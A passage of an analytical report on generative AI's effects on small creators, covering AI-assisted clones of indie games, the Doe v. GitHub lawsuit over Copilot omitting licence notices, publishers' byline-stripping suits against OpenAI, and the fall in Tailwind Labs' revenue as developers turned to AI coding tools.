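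Fear that a copy will come out first can also make developers hurry. Holmér told PC Gamer that the copies made her slightly more motivated, because she wanted to prove the copiers wrong, but "severely" increased her stress. She rushed to set up a Steam page for a game she had barely designed. Later, when attention to her clip had faded and new copies no longer appeared every day, she told 404 Media that she felt free to take her time again.

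Since 2018, Jonah Warren had been showing *Sloppy Forgeries*, a game in which players hurriedly repaint famous pictures. In May 2026 an Instagram user joked under one of his clips about copying it on Roblox, a platform where users, many of them children, make and play games. On 25 June a game called *Closest Painting Wins* appeared there, and people have since played it more than 4.5 million times. Warren released his own game in November, a few months earlier than planned. Klepek (2026) notes in *Fighting in the Clone Wars With Sloppy Forgeries* that nobody knows whether the copier used AI.

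The Roblox page states that the game was "inspired by *Sloppy Forgeries*", so Warren did get credit. But Roblox doesn't let developers add a link, and Warren suspects that the copier included the name to attract Google searches. The copy may not have cost him many sales. Simon Carless, who runs a company that analyses game sales, told Klepek that Roblox and Steam have largely separate audiences.

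None of these reports includes a figure for lost income. Holmér and Kamaboko had nothing for sale, and to estimate their losses, Warren and Studio Bitdot would need to know how their games would have sold without the copies.

### Crowded shops

In *Devs Behind Needle In A Haystack Clone Complain Their Clone Has Been*, Parker (2026) counted at least fourteen copies on Steam eight weeks after Nas posted the haystack clip. The original was hard to pick out among games with almost the same name, such as *A Needle In a Haystack*. How many of the copies were made with AI is not well documented. Parker saw no sign of AI in one of them, *Needle In A Haystack* by the studio NoGlyph.

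NoGlyph then accused another imitator, Little Field Studios, of copying its code. It said the other game contained 13 of NoGlyph's classes (named blocks of code), along with an error message about a component that the other game did not have. NoGlyph's lead developer said that 39 functions were identical byte for byte. Parker called this a typical sign of using AI to decompile a game, which means turning the finished program back into readable code. The evidence comes only from NoGlyph. If it is right, NoGlyph may have a copyright claim over its code, but Studio Bitdot has no such claim over the idea it came up with.

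AI-made games may also be crowding out developers whose games haven't been copied. Valve, the company behind Steam, cancelled the February edition of Steam Next Fest, where developers offer demos of upcoming games. Wen (2026), in *It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of*, reports that people have linked the cancellation to a surge in AI-made projects. Valve said a "recent substantial increase in games" had delayed its reviews, but did not mention AI.

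Shops can push copies down their rankings without deciding which game copied which. Nintendo now ranks best sellers by revenue instead of downloads, which makes it harder for games costing $2 or less to fill the list.

### Developers who stop showing their work

Holmér said the copies discouraged her from posting about her work. In April 2026 Lucas Pope, who made the well-known indie game *Papers, Please*, said he was uncomfortable sharing much of his own work for fear that AI users would copy it. The developer of the horror game *Drunken Goddess Reflux* cancelled a public demo out of the same fear. In October tomo-mana, joint head of the studio GREENHORN in Japan, announced a pause in twice-weekly posts about the role-playing game *Project Solaris* until it was clear that the posts would not make the game easy to copy.

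That announcement followed a story about a ransom demand that may not be true. 松本 (2026), in *AIクローンゲームを先に出すぞと“身代金”要求*, reports that the developer Weasel Pit received an email from someone who had supposedly recreated its game *Iron Pilgrim* with AI. The sender threatened to publish the copy on Steam unless Weasel Pit handed over $200 worth of Steam items within 24 hours. The website InTheIndie suspected a publicity stunt, noting that Weasel Pit had once threatened to make a free version of another developer's game. Weasel Pit apologised for that threat but denied inventing the email, and a second studio reported a similar demand from a sender using the same name. Both reports come from the developers themselves.

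Small studios depend on free publicity, most of which they would lose by hiding their games to avoid being copied. The fishing game *Scale the Depths* began as a publicly playable entry in a 2024 contest. YouTubers' videos about it drew several million views, and by the end of February 2025, over a year before it went on sale, more than 15,000 people had added it to their Steam wishlists.

zukalous, who writes about marketing for indie developers, thinks they should go on showing their games early. In his view a copy is a serious threat only if the original has already gone extremely viral, has no distinctive art style and belongs to a familiar genre. He reckons that 99% of games are safe. He has no data behind that number, and he sells marketing courses, but the criteria fit the haystack game and Holmér's prototype well. They don't allow for a copier with a grudge, like Kamaboko's.

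### Copying before generative AI

Companies were copying unreleased games long before AI could write them. Ben Esposito spent about six years making *Donut County*, in which the player moves a hole that grows as it swallows things, and he showed it at conventions during development. Two months before its release in August 2018, the French company Voodoo published *Hole.io*, a free phone game with the same central idea. Voodoo's game was multiplayer and had no story, but in *Donut County developer calls out clone of his unreleased game on Twitter* (2018), Pocket Gamer doubted that Voodoo had thought of the hole independently. *Hole.io* topped Apple's chart of free games.

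It was also cheap to make. In Kotaku Australia's *Clever Indie Game Doughnut County Isn’t Even Out Yet*, Esposito said he had found its artwork in a ready-made pack sold for $20. Around that time, Voodoo received a reported $200 million from Goldman Sachs.

Copies hurt developers' morale then, as they do now. A clone of *Ridiculous Fishing*, an earlier phone game, also came out before the original. Rami Ismail, one of the game's developers, recalled in Kotaku's *Clever Indie Game Donut County Isn't Even Out Yet* that for months afterwards he and his colleagues stared at their computers "without any spark or enthusiasm".

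Voodoo itself later sued a rival, Rollic Games, for copying its woodcarving game, and won. Rollic's game had come out first, but the dispute concerned a later update to it. At least one French court has therefore protected a game from imitation, but most solo developers could not afford such a lawsuit.

Jeremy Morris, who studies media at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told 404 Media that AI "just amplifies" an old problem. He is right that the motive is old, but AI has made much smaller projects worth copying. Before AI, Voodoo had little reason to bother with a project as small as a typing game that a YouTuber had been making for a few weeks.

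### Originals and newcomers that did well

*Donut County* succeeded despite coming out after a copy, and Apple named it iPhone Game of the Year for 2018, as its App Store page records. The copies of *Scale the Depths* may even have helped the original. Its makers got one copy taken off Google's store but not Apple's, partly because the copiers had used AI filters to alter the stolen artwork. Automaton's *The developers of a viral fishing game faced countless AI slop* reports, citing the game's lead artist, that the copiers advertised with footage of the original, and that a significant number of players tried a copy, disliked it and went looking for the real game. The artist gave no figures, and the footage could help only because players had a better game to find. Holmér's clip and the press coverage of its copies brought her plenty of attention, but she had nothing to sell and, at first,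 no Steam page where people could sign up for news.

Small creators have also made money using AI tools. On 13 November 2026, a solo developer working as Optima Arch released their first game, *Slotbound*, in which players pull the lever of a slot machine to summon an army. GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam* reports that it sold more than 200,000 copies in six days and took nearly $1.33 million in its first week, before Steam's share. Optima Arch had no traditional background in game development and had said openly since at least July that AI was involved throughout. もぐ水 (2026), in *『スロットバウンド*, says development took about eight months and credits the game's popularity to its design, especially the way players can pass one unit's skills to another.

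## GitHub Copilot and code whose licence requires credit

Crescentyr and Freya Holmér had no good way to stop people copying their games, because copyright does not cover a game's rules. Programmers are in a stronger position because copyright covers their code, and many of them give it away on the condition that they are credited. Since 2021, AI models trained on this code have sometimes reproduced it without credit. A group of programmers sued over this in 2022 and lost the main part of their case in September 2026.

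### How a licence makes credit a condition

Makers of open-source software publish its source code and let others use and change it. GitHub, which Microsoft bought for $7.5 billion in 2018, hosts more of this code than any other service. According to Judge Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), one of the most common licence conditions is attribution, which requires anyone who passes on the code, or something derived from it, to include a copy of the licence with the author's name and copyright notice.

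The MIT licence, one of the most popular, lets anyone use, change and sell the code without paying. In return, the copyright notice and the licence text "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish it on the same terms.

Suppose the bicycle mechanic writes a program that works out how long a wheel's spokes should be, and puts it on GitHub. One of its files begins like this:

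```
# Copyright (c) 2019 [the mechanic's name]
# MIT Licence: see the file LICENSE

def spoke_length(rim, flange, offset, angle):
    return sqrt(rim**2 + flange**2 + offset**2
                - 2*rim*flange*cos(angle)) - 1.2
```

A company that makes an app for bicycle shops can use her program without asking or paying, as long as it keeps the notice and includes the licence. If it deletes them, it breaks the condition of that permission. The condition matters when someone takes the whole program or a large part of it. One borrowed line is probably not a "substantial portion", and nobody owns the formula, which is ordinary geometry.

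An American appeals court enforced such a condition in 2008, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Robert Jacobsen, a physicist, ran a volunteer project that made free software for model railways. A commercial rival copied some of its files and left out the authors' names and the licence terms. The court held that breaking the conditions of a free licence could be copyright infringement. It reasoned that people who charge nothing for their code can still profit from it, for example by building a reputation.

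### How the notice gets lost

GitHub launched Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2021. It ran on a version of OpenAI's Codex model, and its training data included the public code on GitHub.

When a user types `def spoke_length(`, the model produces the most likely continuation. The notice in the mechanic's file comes before that point, so even a model that had memorised the file perfectly would continue with the formula and not with her name. Saveri, Butterick and colleagues (2025) note in *Appellants' Opening Brief* that programmers usually put this information at the top of every file so that people can find it easily. A model completing a function further down therefore won't repeat it.

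A model can write a licence notice if the user starts one, but it may be the wrong one. In July 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher showed Copilot reproducing a famous function from the 1999 game *Quake III Arena*, including the original programmers' comments. When he prompted it for a licence, Copilot gave terms that were not the game's.

In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, posted a picture of Copilot's output next to a function from his library for handling large tables of numbers. The output closely followed his code but omitted his name and licence. His prompt included the prefix that his library uses in its function names, which must have helped the model reproduce the code. Alex Graveley, who had led the creation of Copilot, replied that the two pieces of code were "similar, but different".

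GitHub had looked for such copying before the launch. Albert Ziegler, a researcher there, examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to about 300 employees. An automatic search flagged 473 that overlapped heavily with the training data. Ziegler then removed repeats, standard lists and code that the user had already begun to copy, which left 41. That is about one suggestion in 11,000, or one per programmer every ten weeks. GitHub later said that about 1% of suggestions contained a passage of more than 150 characters that matched the training data. That rate is much higher, probably in large part because Ziegler excluded so many matches.

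All 41 of Ziegler's cases appeared in at least ten different files in the training data, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found about repeated text. Copilot is therefore more likely to reproduce the mechanic's program if hundreds of other projects have copied it.

### What the programmers claimed

In November 2022, several anonymous programmers brought a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, represented them with the Joseph Saveri Law Firm. Their main claim was about missing credit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* points out that the programmers did not accuse the companies of copyright infringement.

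It relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. The section protects copyright management information (CMI), which includes the author's name, the title, the copyright notice and the licence terms attached to a work. It prohibits people from intentionally removing or altering this information without permission, and from distributing copies of a work when they know that someone has removed it. In either case, the person must have known, or had reason to know, that this would help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. Forgetting to credit an author therefore does not violate the section.

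This law has a practical advantage for small creators, because courts have generally not required them to register their work before bringing a section 1202 claim. Americans must register a work with the Copyright Office before suing for ordinary infringement, and few programmers register the code they give away.

The penalties can also be large, at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The 2022 complaint assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received just one unlawful suggestion, and counted three violations in each, for the missing name, notice and licence terms. That makes 3.6 million violations, or $9 billion at the minimum penalty. One suggestion per user was a guess, but the possible total is why both sides took the claim so seriously.

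The complaint also alleged fraud, unjust enrichment and false designation of origin, which resembles the trademark argument that failed in *Dastar*. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023. The section 1202(b) claim about missing notices lasted longer. The programmers supported it with examples of Copilot reproducing their own code "essentially verbatim".

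Tigar ruled that section 1202(b) applies only when the copy without the notice is identical to the original, a rule that lawyers call identicality. The programmers had alleged near-identical copies with trivial variations. If Copilot gave a user the mechanic's function with `rim` changed to `r`, for example, the function would work exactly the same way but fail Tigar's test. He therefore dismissed the claim for good in June 2024. That September he paused the case so that the programmers could appeal on identicality, and in December the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed to hear the appeal.

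Saveri and colleagues argued that the statute never mentions identical copies, and they cited three district courts that had read it the same way. They wrote that if Tigar was right, a wrongdoer could strip an author's name and escape the law with "just one cosmetic change". They had a point, because someone who copies a 2,000-line program, deletes the notice and renames a variable has done just what Congress wanted to prevent.

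### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the programmers had standing, meaning an injury real enough to bring before a federal court, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would harm them. But it agreed with Tigar that their claim failed.

The court reasoned that Copilot generates new code that never had a notice, rather than copying a programmer's file and deleting the notice. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that had supported the defendants, quotes the central passage. A plaintiff must allege that the defendant "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works". Showing that a similar work lacks the notice is not enough.

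This test differs from identicality. CCIA acknowledges that a close resemblance can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, so changing one variable name does not protect a copier. But an exact match may not be enough to sustain a claim against an AI company if the model generated the code piece by piece. Suppose one person downloads the mechanic's program and deletes the first two lines, while another gets the same program from Copilot without those lines. They end up with the same file, but under the court's reasoning, a section 1202(b) claim is much easier to make against the person who deleted the lines.

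The programmers also argued that the companies had copied whole files and stripped out the notices before training the model on them. If true, that would be removal in the plainest sense. The brief described this theory in its opening paragraph but listed only identicality as a question for the appeal. The judges held that the programmers had forfeited the theory and declined to consider it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that this was because they had not given enough notice that they wished to pursue it. Another plaintiff could therefore still raise it in the western states.

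Two claims for breach of contract remain before Tigar. One rests on the open-source licences and suits the facts better than section 1202(b) does, because the licences require users to include the notice, not just leave it in place. But a contract claim normally compensates for actual loss and carries no fixed penalty, and it is hard to say what a programmer has lost when someone uses her free code without naming her. The photographers Sprigman and colleagues studied priced credit for a single use at about $4 to $15.

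The programmers have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, unless they sought a rehearing or an extension. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, cited the ruling a day after it came out, against music publishers who are suing over song lyrics.

### Names stripped from news articles before training

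Two lawsuits in New York centre on the legal theory the programmers forfeited. Raw Story and AlterNet, two progressive news sites, sued OpenAI in February 2024, and so did The Intercept, an investigative news organisation. These publishers are bigger than most of the creators in this report, but they depend on the same law.

News sites mix articles with menus, advertisements and links, so developers who want only the articles use software that extracts the main text and discards the rest. OpenAI has described using two such programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to prepare the training data for GPT-2, an early model. A byline or copyright notice outside the main text can disappear along with the advertisements. The publishers say that OpenAI intentionally removed their names this way.

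Raw Story and AlterNet had not seen ChatGPT's training data. According to Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), they relied partly on approximations of it, in which their articles appeared without the credits. They also reasoned that ChatGPT would include the credits in its answers if they had been in the training data. That inference is weak because models often fail to name authors whose names they have seen, as Zhong and colleagues showed with research papers.

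The trial judges disagreed about whether the publishers had suffered any injury. In November 2024, Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the Raw Story case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024), she reasoned that removing an author's name from an article in a training set does no concrete harm unless somebody then distributes the article.

Two weeks later, in the same court, Judge Jed Rakoff let The Intercept's removal claim against OpenAI continue. OpenAI had argued that American law traditionally offers no remedy for a lack of attribution. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Intercept Media, Inc. v. Open AI, Inc*, explains that Rakoff treated the injury as a kind of harm to property that copyright has long protected against. He also found it plausible that OpenAI knew the removal could help ChatGPT's users infringe copyright. But he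 dismissed the claim that OpenAI had distributed the stripped articles, because The Intercept had no facts to support it.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above both judges, revived the Raw Story case on 4 December 2026. Keller (2026), in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance*, reported that one judge at the March hearing was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer could not explain whether removing the credits had involved duplicating the articles. That question decided the appeal. Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own victory, says the court accepted that text extraction, as the publishers describe it, makes unauthorised copies, which is a traditional form of copyright injury. The publishers may now amend their complaint.

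Faisal (2026) reports in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* that the vote was 2–1. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if their names had stayed attached. This is a good objection, because if the injury is the copying, the missing name adds little to it. The majority left open whether losing the name is an injury by itself, so Raw Story won the right to sue over missing credit on the basis of a different injury.

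Neither publisher has yet proved its case. In September, OpenAI asked for a ruling without a trial in a group of news lawsuits that includes The Intercept's. Judge Sidney Stein will also consider whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). If he decides that it is, the claims about missing names could fail too, because section 1202(b) requires a link to infringement. Richard Kadrey and his fellow authors lost a similar claim against Meta in June 2025 because the judge had already found that Meta's training was fair use, so there was no infringement that removing the notices could have concealed.

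Even a complete victory might not put a journalist's name into ChatGPT's answers. A court could award damages and require AI companies to keep bylines in their training files, but a model trained on those files could still repeat the facts without naming the journalist.

### Should the law require credit?

The programmers wanted courts to treat missing credit as a harm in its own right. Saveri and colleagues argued that removing notices hides the companies' copying and leads Copilot's users to break licences unknowingly. A programmer who receives the mechanic's code with its notice can comply by keeping two lines, but without the notice they don't know there is a licence to follow. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, joined three publishing groups in a brief supporting the appeal.

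The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the programmers' reading of the statute. In a post about its brief, EFF (2025) warned that this reading would create a "freestanding right of attribution", which Congress had never passed. A critic who quotes a few lines of a poem, or an artist who makes a parody, might then be sued for leaving out the copyright notice, even though their use of the work is legal. EFF conceded that many such defendants would eventually win under other limits in the statute. But it expected the cost of a lawsuit and the size of the penalties to frighten people into settling, and it said that some lawyers already make a business of such threats.

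The $9 billion calculation partly supports EFF's fear, since a law with a minimum penalty of $2,500 for each missing notice is a poor tool for deciding when credit is due. EFF's reading of the text is also convincing, because the statute punishes removal, and "removal" would be an odd word for leaving out a notice that was never there.

But EFF's examples involve people who choose what to quote and usually know whose work it is. A company whose product reproduces hundreds of lines of licensed code is in a different position, and so is its customer, who doesn't know where the code came from. A narrower rule could require AI companies to check long passages of output for close matches with public code and to show the author's notice when they find one. This rule wouldn't affect critics and parodists, and GitHub has already built at least part of the technology it would require.

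### How Copilot checks for matches

Since 2022 Copilot has had a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. GitHub later added code referencing, which shows users where the matching code came from. Both features compare a suggestion and some surrounding code with an index of public code on GitHub, ignoring differences in spacing. The threshold for a match is about 150 characters.

If the user has chosen to block suggestions that match existing code, Copilot hides them. If the user allows them, Copilot shows links to the files that contain the code and names any licence it found with them. The user can then copy the author's notice into the new program, but Copilot does not do this automatically. Blocking protects the user from a licence dispute and stops the copying, but only the links can give the author credit.

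The feature misses several kinds of copying:

- Short passages fall below the threshold. The mechanic's `spoke_length` function has only about 120 characters, so Copilot would not flag it unless the code around it matched as well.
- The index covers public code on GitHub and nothing else. If the mechanic had published her program only on her own website, Copilot would find no match.
- GitHub updates the index every few months, so it leaves out the newest code.
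- A matching passage with different variable names can slip through. Davis said that he had switched on the blocking setting when Copilot produced its version of his function.

When Copilot does find matches, its list does not establish which repository had the code first. A popular function may be in hundreds of repositories, and some may have dropped the author's notice or put a different licence on the code. A careful user could then follow a link, copy the notice and credit the wrong person. To find the original, GitHub would have to compare the dates and histories of the copies, and the earliest copy on GitHub might still have come from somewhere else.

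### Whether models know the right licence

A matching tool would matter less if models could name the right licence themselves. Xu, Gao, He and Zhou tested whether 14 language models could do this in their benchmark *LiCoEval* (2024). They gave each model the beginnings of real open-source functions and looked for completions so close to the original that the model could not reasonably have written them independently. This strict standard excludes simple functions that any competent programmer would write the same way, but it also misses looser copying.

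Even for the best models, between 0.88% and 2.01% of completions met the standard. Xu and colleagues found that most models could not provide the correct licence for this code, and that they did particularly badly with copyleft licences. Mistakes with these licences can have the most serious consequences for the user, who may have to publish a whole program's source code or remove the copied part.

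The percentages come from prompts that began with real functions, so they don't measure how often copying happens in everyday use. The 14 models are also old now. AI tools have gone from suggesting a few lines to writing whole programs, where even a low rate per function can add up. If a program had 500 functions and 1% of them were close copies, five would need a notice, and the programmer would have to identify them.

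## Tailwind, a free tool used more while its website was visited less

Tailwind Labs, a small Canadian company, makes Tailwind CSS, a free open-source tool for styling web pages. Unlike the programmers who sued GitHub, it got plenty of credit for its work, but it still lost most of its income. In a 2025 survey cited in BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*, 51% of respondents used Tailwind, more than used any other tool of its kind. In January 2026 the company laid off three of its four engineers, and its founder, Adam Wathan, blamed AI.

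### How a free tool made money

CSS is the language that controls the colours, spacing and layout of a web page. Tailwind gives developers short names for common styles, which they can put straight into a page. If the bicycle mechanic wanted a blue button to sell her repair manual, she could write this:

```
<button class="bg-blue-600 text-white px-4 py-2 rounded">
  Buy the repair manual
</button>
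```

Here `bg-blue-600` makes the background blue, `px-4` adds space on the left and right, and `rounded` rounds the corners. Few people can remember all the names, so developers kept looking them up in the documentation on Tailwind's website.

The same website advertised the company's paid products, mostly ready-made page templates and components such as menus and forms. *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (Gooding, 2026) gives the prices as $299 for one person and $979 for a team of up to 25. Customers paid once for lifetime access, including anything the company added later.

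The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* describes how Tailwind usually made a sale. A developer searched Google for help, landed on the documentation, noticed the paid products and sometimes bought one. Wathan said customers had no other way of finding the paid products. For several years, these sales supported a team that grew to eight people. But a developer who asks an AI coding tool for a blue button gets the code without opening the documentation.

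### What Wathan disclosed

In November 2025 a developer offered to add a plain-text version of the documentation for language models to read. Wathan did not answer for nearly two months, while people complained about the delay. He turned the offer down the day after the layoffs, in a GitHub comment that Willison (2026) quotes. He wrote that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was "down close to 80%", although Tailwind was more popular and growing faster than ever.

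He added on his podcast that Tailwind was about three times as popular as when visits peaked. If use tripled while visits fell by 40%, the number of visits relative to use fell to a fifth of its earlier level. Over the holidays, he had calculated that the company would be unable to pay its staff in about six months if nothing changed.

Wathan refused the plain-text version because he expected it to reduce visits further. He said in Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding* that he hated that things that would be good for users were bad for business. The refusal probably protected very little because AI companies' crawlers could already read the ordinary documentation, as Gooding points out.

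### Credit without discovery

Better attribution would not have solved this problem. Developers knew that the code came from Tailwind, and AI tools helped spread Tailwind by producing so much of it. Tailwind's MIT licence already requires credit, but hardly anyone buys a product after reading a licence notice.

If every chatbot had added "this uses Tailwind CSS, by Tailwind Labs" to its answers, the mechanic would have known whose work her button used. But Tailwind Labs depended on people coming across products they had not asked about. She would still have had no reason to visit the website, so she would not have learned there that the company also sold complete shop pages.

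An AI answer could in principle mention Tailwind's paid products, though The Decoder notes that the proposed plain-text files left them out. Wathan could have included them, but an AI tool that read the files might still have omitted them from its answers.

### Was AI the cause?

Wathan said AI hurt the business in two ways. Fewer developers saw the advertisements, and those who did needed the products less because AI could make components for them. In Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business*, he also mentioned causes unrelated to AI. When revenue peaked in early 2023, developers were still discovering Tailwind and switching to it from other tools. By early 2026, he felt that everyone had heard of it, which was bad for a company that relied on new customers because existing ones never had to pay again. Its components also had more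 free competitors than at the peak. He called AI "a big part of the story" but not necessarily all of it.

These causes should affect the figures differently:

| Possible cause | Visits to the documentation | Revenue per visit |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers developers' questions | Falls | Little change |
| AI writes the components | Little change | Falls |
| Free competitors improve | Little change | Falls |
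| Most likely buyers already have lifetime access | Little change | Falls |

Visits fell by 40% but revenue fell by about 80%, so revenue per visit dropped by about two-thirds. The lost visits therefore explain only part of the lost revenue, unless the people who stopped coming were much more likely to buy than those who stayed. That is possible, because beginners have the most questions and have not bought anything yet.

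The two percentages cannot show how much of the remaining fall came from AI-written components, free competitors or lifetime access, but the timing offers a little evidence. Wathan said that revenue had declined gradually since early 2023, and when he plotted it, he found a fairly steady drop of about $15,000 a month. AI coding tools were weak in 2023 and very good by the end of 2025, so if they had been the only cause, sales should have held up at first and then fallen sharply. The early decline was probably due more to the other causes, such as a shrinking number of developers new to Tailwind.

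For the later part, AI is a better explanation. Rob Walling, who hosts the podcast and invests in small software companies, said AI was also badly hurting the few component sellers he works with. Tailwind Labs could settle more of the question by publishing the monthly share of first-time visitors who bought something. If that share fell after a big improvement in AI coding tools, it would be hard to blame the fall on customers who had bought years earlier.

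### Was it a weak business?

Dries Buytaert, who created the open-source publishing system Drupal, responded to the news by saying that AI had exposed a weak business model. Tom Wilkie, chief technology officer of Grafana Labs, was harsher in LeadDev's *What Tailwind teaches us about open source in the age of AI* (2026), saying that AI was an excuse and that open-source businesses had often failed before it existed. His company gives away a limited version of its software and sells a fuller one, and fewer than 1% of its 25 million users pay.

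Tailwind's business model had two obvious weaknesses. The company relied on a single way of finding customers, and it sold code, which AI is good at writing. Walling thought charging annually would have slowed the decline. Wathan agreed that teams might have paid yearly, but doubted it would have worked for individuals, who could have subscribed, downloaded everything and cancelled. He also thought anyone who switched to AI would have cancelled anyway.

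Still, "weak" seems unfair to a business that supported a free tool for years and, as Wathan readily says, made its founders a lot of money. Other business models may be just as vulnerable. Konstantin Vinogradov, an investor in open-source projects, told LeadDev that companies like Wilkie's could be affected next, once AI agents can build the paid features on top of the free version.

### Sponsors, then a sale

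Wathan's comment and podcast spread widely. According to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* (2026), Vercel, Gumroad, Google AI Studio, Lovable and Macroscope announced sponsorships within 48 hours. Wathan later told Walling that sponsorship alone now covered the company's expenses.

He doubted it would last, since sponsors could cut what amounted to charity whenever money was short. In *How can Tailwind CSS be so popular yet still struggle with sustainability*, Mensching (2026) had the same worry about the roughly 70 companies then sponsoring the project. He recalled that donors gave millions of dollars for a year or two after Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL, and then lost interest.

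Sponsorship also depended partly on website visits. Tailwind Labs' *Partners* page offered to put a sponsor's brand "in front of millions of developers", and one sponsor praised the value of appearing on the homepage. That offer is worth less if developers stop visiting the website.

Wathan meanwhile began work on ui.sh, a paid product that helps AI tools design better pages. On 9 September 2026 he announced that the company was joining Shopify, which makes software for online shops and was already a Tailwind sponsor. He wrote in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that developers were installing Tailwind more than 110 million times a week. The team will keep maintaining the tool under the same free licence, but it has stopped selling its templates and ui.sh to new customers. BetaKit reports that the companies did not disclose the price.

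Tailwind's users have therefore lost nothing so far. The tool's future is secure because a large company depends on it, but most free software lacks that protection.

### Could there be less free software in future?

Miklós Koren and three fellow economists examined what might happen if many projects lost their returns in the same way. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) presents their mathematical model of developers who write packages, or reusable pieces of software, and the people who use them.

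A developer in the model invests in writing a package before knowing how good it will be. If it turns out well enough, the developer invests again to release and maintain it. The developer then earns a fixed amount for each user who interacts with the project directly, for example by reading its documentation. This amount represents everything a maintainer might gain from attention, including sales, job offers and reputation. Each user picks a package and then decides whether to use it directly or through an AI tool. In the main version of the model, the developer earns nothing from people who use the package through AI.

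AI makes each package more useful, which also makes new software cheaper to write because developers build on existing packages. But it reduces the reward per user. If *v* is the share of users who go through AI, that reward falls to (1 − *v*) of its old value, while the usefulness of each package is multiplied by (1 − *v*)^(−1/θ), where θ measures how readily people switch between direct use and AI.

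Koren and colleagues work through a case in which 70% of users go through AI and θ is 3. Each package becomes about 49% more useful, and new software costs about 12% less to write. With that saving, the reward to developers could fall by about 11% without reducing the number who write packages, but in this case it falls by 70%.

The number of packages that developers release is proportional to the reward divided by the cost of releasing and maintaining one, so it falls by 70% as well. With the economists' preferred values for the other parameters, their formulas also imply that average quality falls by 5%. Users get more out of each package but have far fewer to choose from, and their total benefit falls by about 36%. Part of the damage compounds, because having fewer packages to build on makes each new one more expensive to write.

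The outcome is much better if developers use AI but users still deal with projects directly. More developers then write software, its quality rises, and users benefit. The harm comes entirely from users losing contact with maintainers.

There is good evidence that AI reduces this contact. Koren and colleagues found that downloads of Tailwind rose while questions about it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, declined. They also cite a study that found activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to the chatbot. But they do not test whether developers have released less software as a result.

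That prediction depends heavily on the assumption that rewards come from direct users. Employers pay many maintainers for their work, and the economists cite a survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through employees' time. The Tailwind team at Shopify no longer needs anyone to visit its website. In the 70% case, though, at least 84% of the reward would have to come from sources such as employers to keep as many developers writing packages as before.

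The model probably also underestimates how much AI saves developers. In the model, AI makes existing packages easier to build on but doesn't reduce the cost of the developer's own labour. Wathan told Tighten that he could ask Claude from his phone for a routine addition to Tailwind and have code like his own about ten minutes later. If AI reduced the cost of releasing and maintaining a package by 70%, the model's formula would show no fall in the number of packages. But AI also creates some new work for maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI output, which volunteers spent hours checking.

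Some of the numbers are also rough. No one has measured how easily users swap one open-source package for another, so the economists borrowed an estimate from research on video games. The 36% figure is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast, though their warning is plausible for projects that depend on attention.

They propose that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how often AI tools use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. In the 70% case, a user who came through AI would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user to keep as many developers writing packages. The open-source experts who spoke to LeadDev generally thought AI companies had no duty to pay. Carlos Rolo, an open-source contributor, said the responsibility lay with the businesses that benefit from the software.

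### Maintainers nobody rescued

Most free software gets very little attention, with or without AI. Koren and colleagues report that only 10.32 million of about 125 million projects on GitHub have ever received a star, which users give to projects they like.

Money is just as unevenly spread among projects that people use. PostHog's *Open source sponsorship* page lists monthly payments of $2,500 to Tailwind, $1,000 to rrweb, which the company uses for session recordings, and $149 to Tiptap, the text editor used in its notebooks. Ecosyste.ms' *Tailwind CSS* page has a donation fund for 1,483 projects connected with Tailwind. It lists no funders and a total of $0, though donors may be paying some of those projects directly.

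One of the projects is tailwind-merge, which resolves conflicts between Tailwind styles and which the fund lists at 15.4 million downloads. An undated copy of the GitHub page *Become a sponsor to Dany Castillo* shows that its maintainer had six current sponsors and eleven past ones, with sponsorships starting at $1 a month. A maintainer with so little income has less to lose from AI than Tailwind Labs did, but also has little chance of attracting 70 sponsors through a podcast.

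Some projects cannot tell whether they are losing visitors. In the forum thread *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options*, a participant worried that fewer visits to the documentation of Django, a free tool for building websites, would make it harder to attract sponsors. The Django website had no visitor statistics to check.

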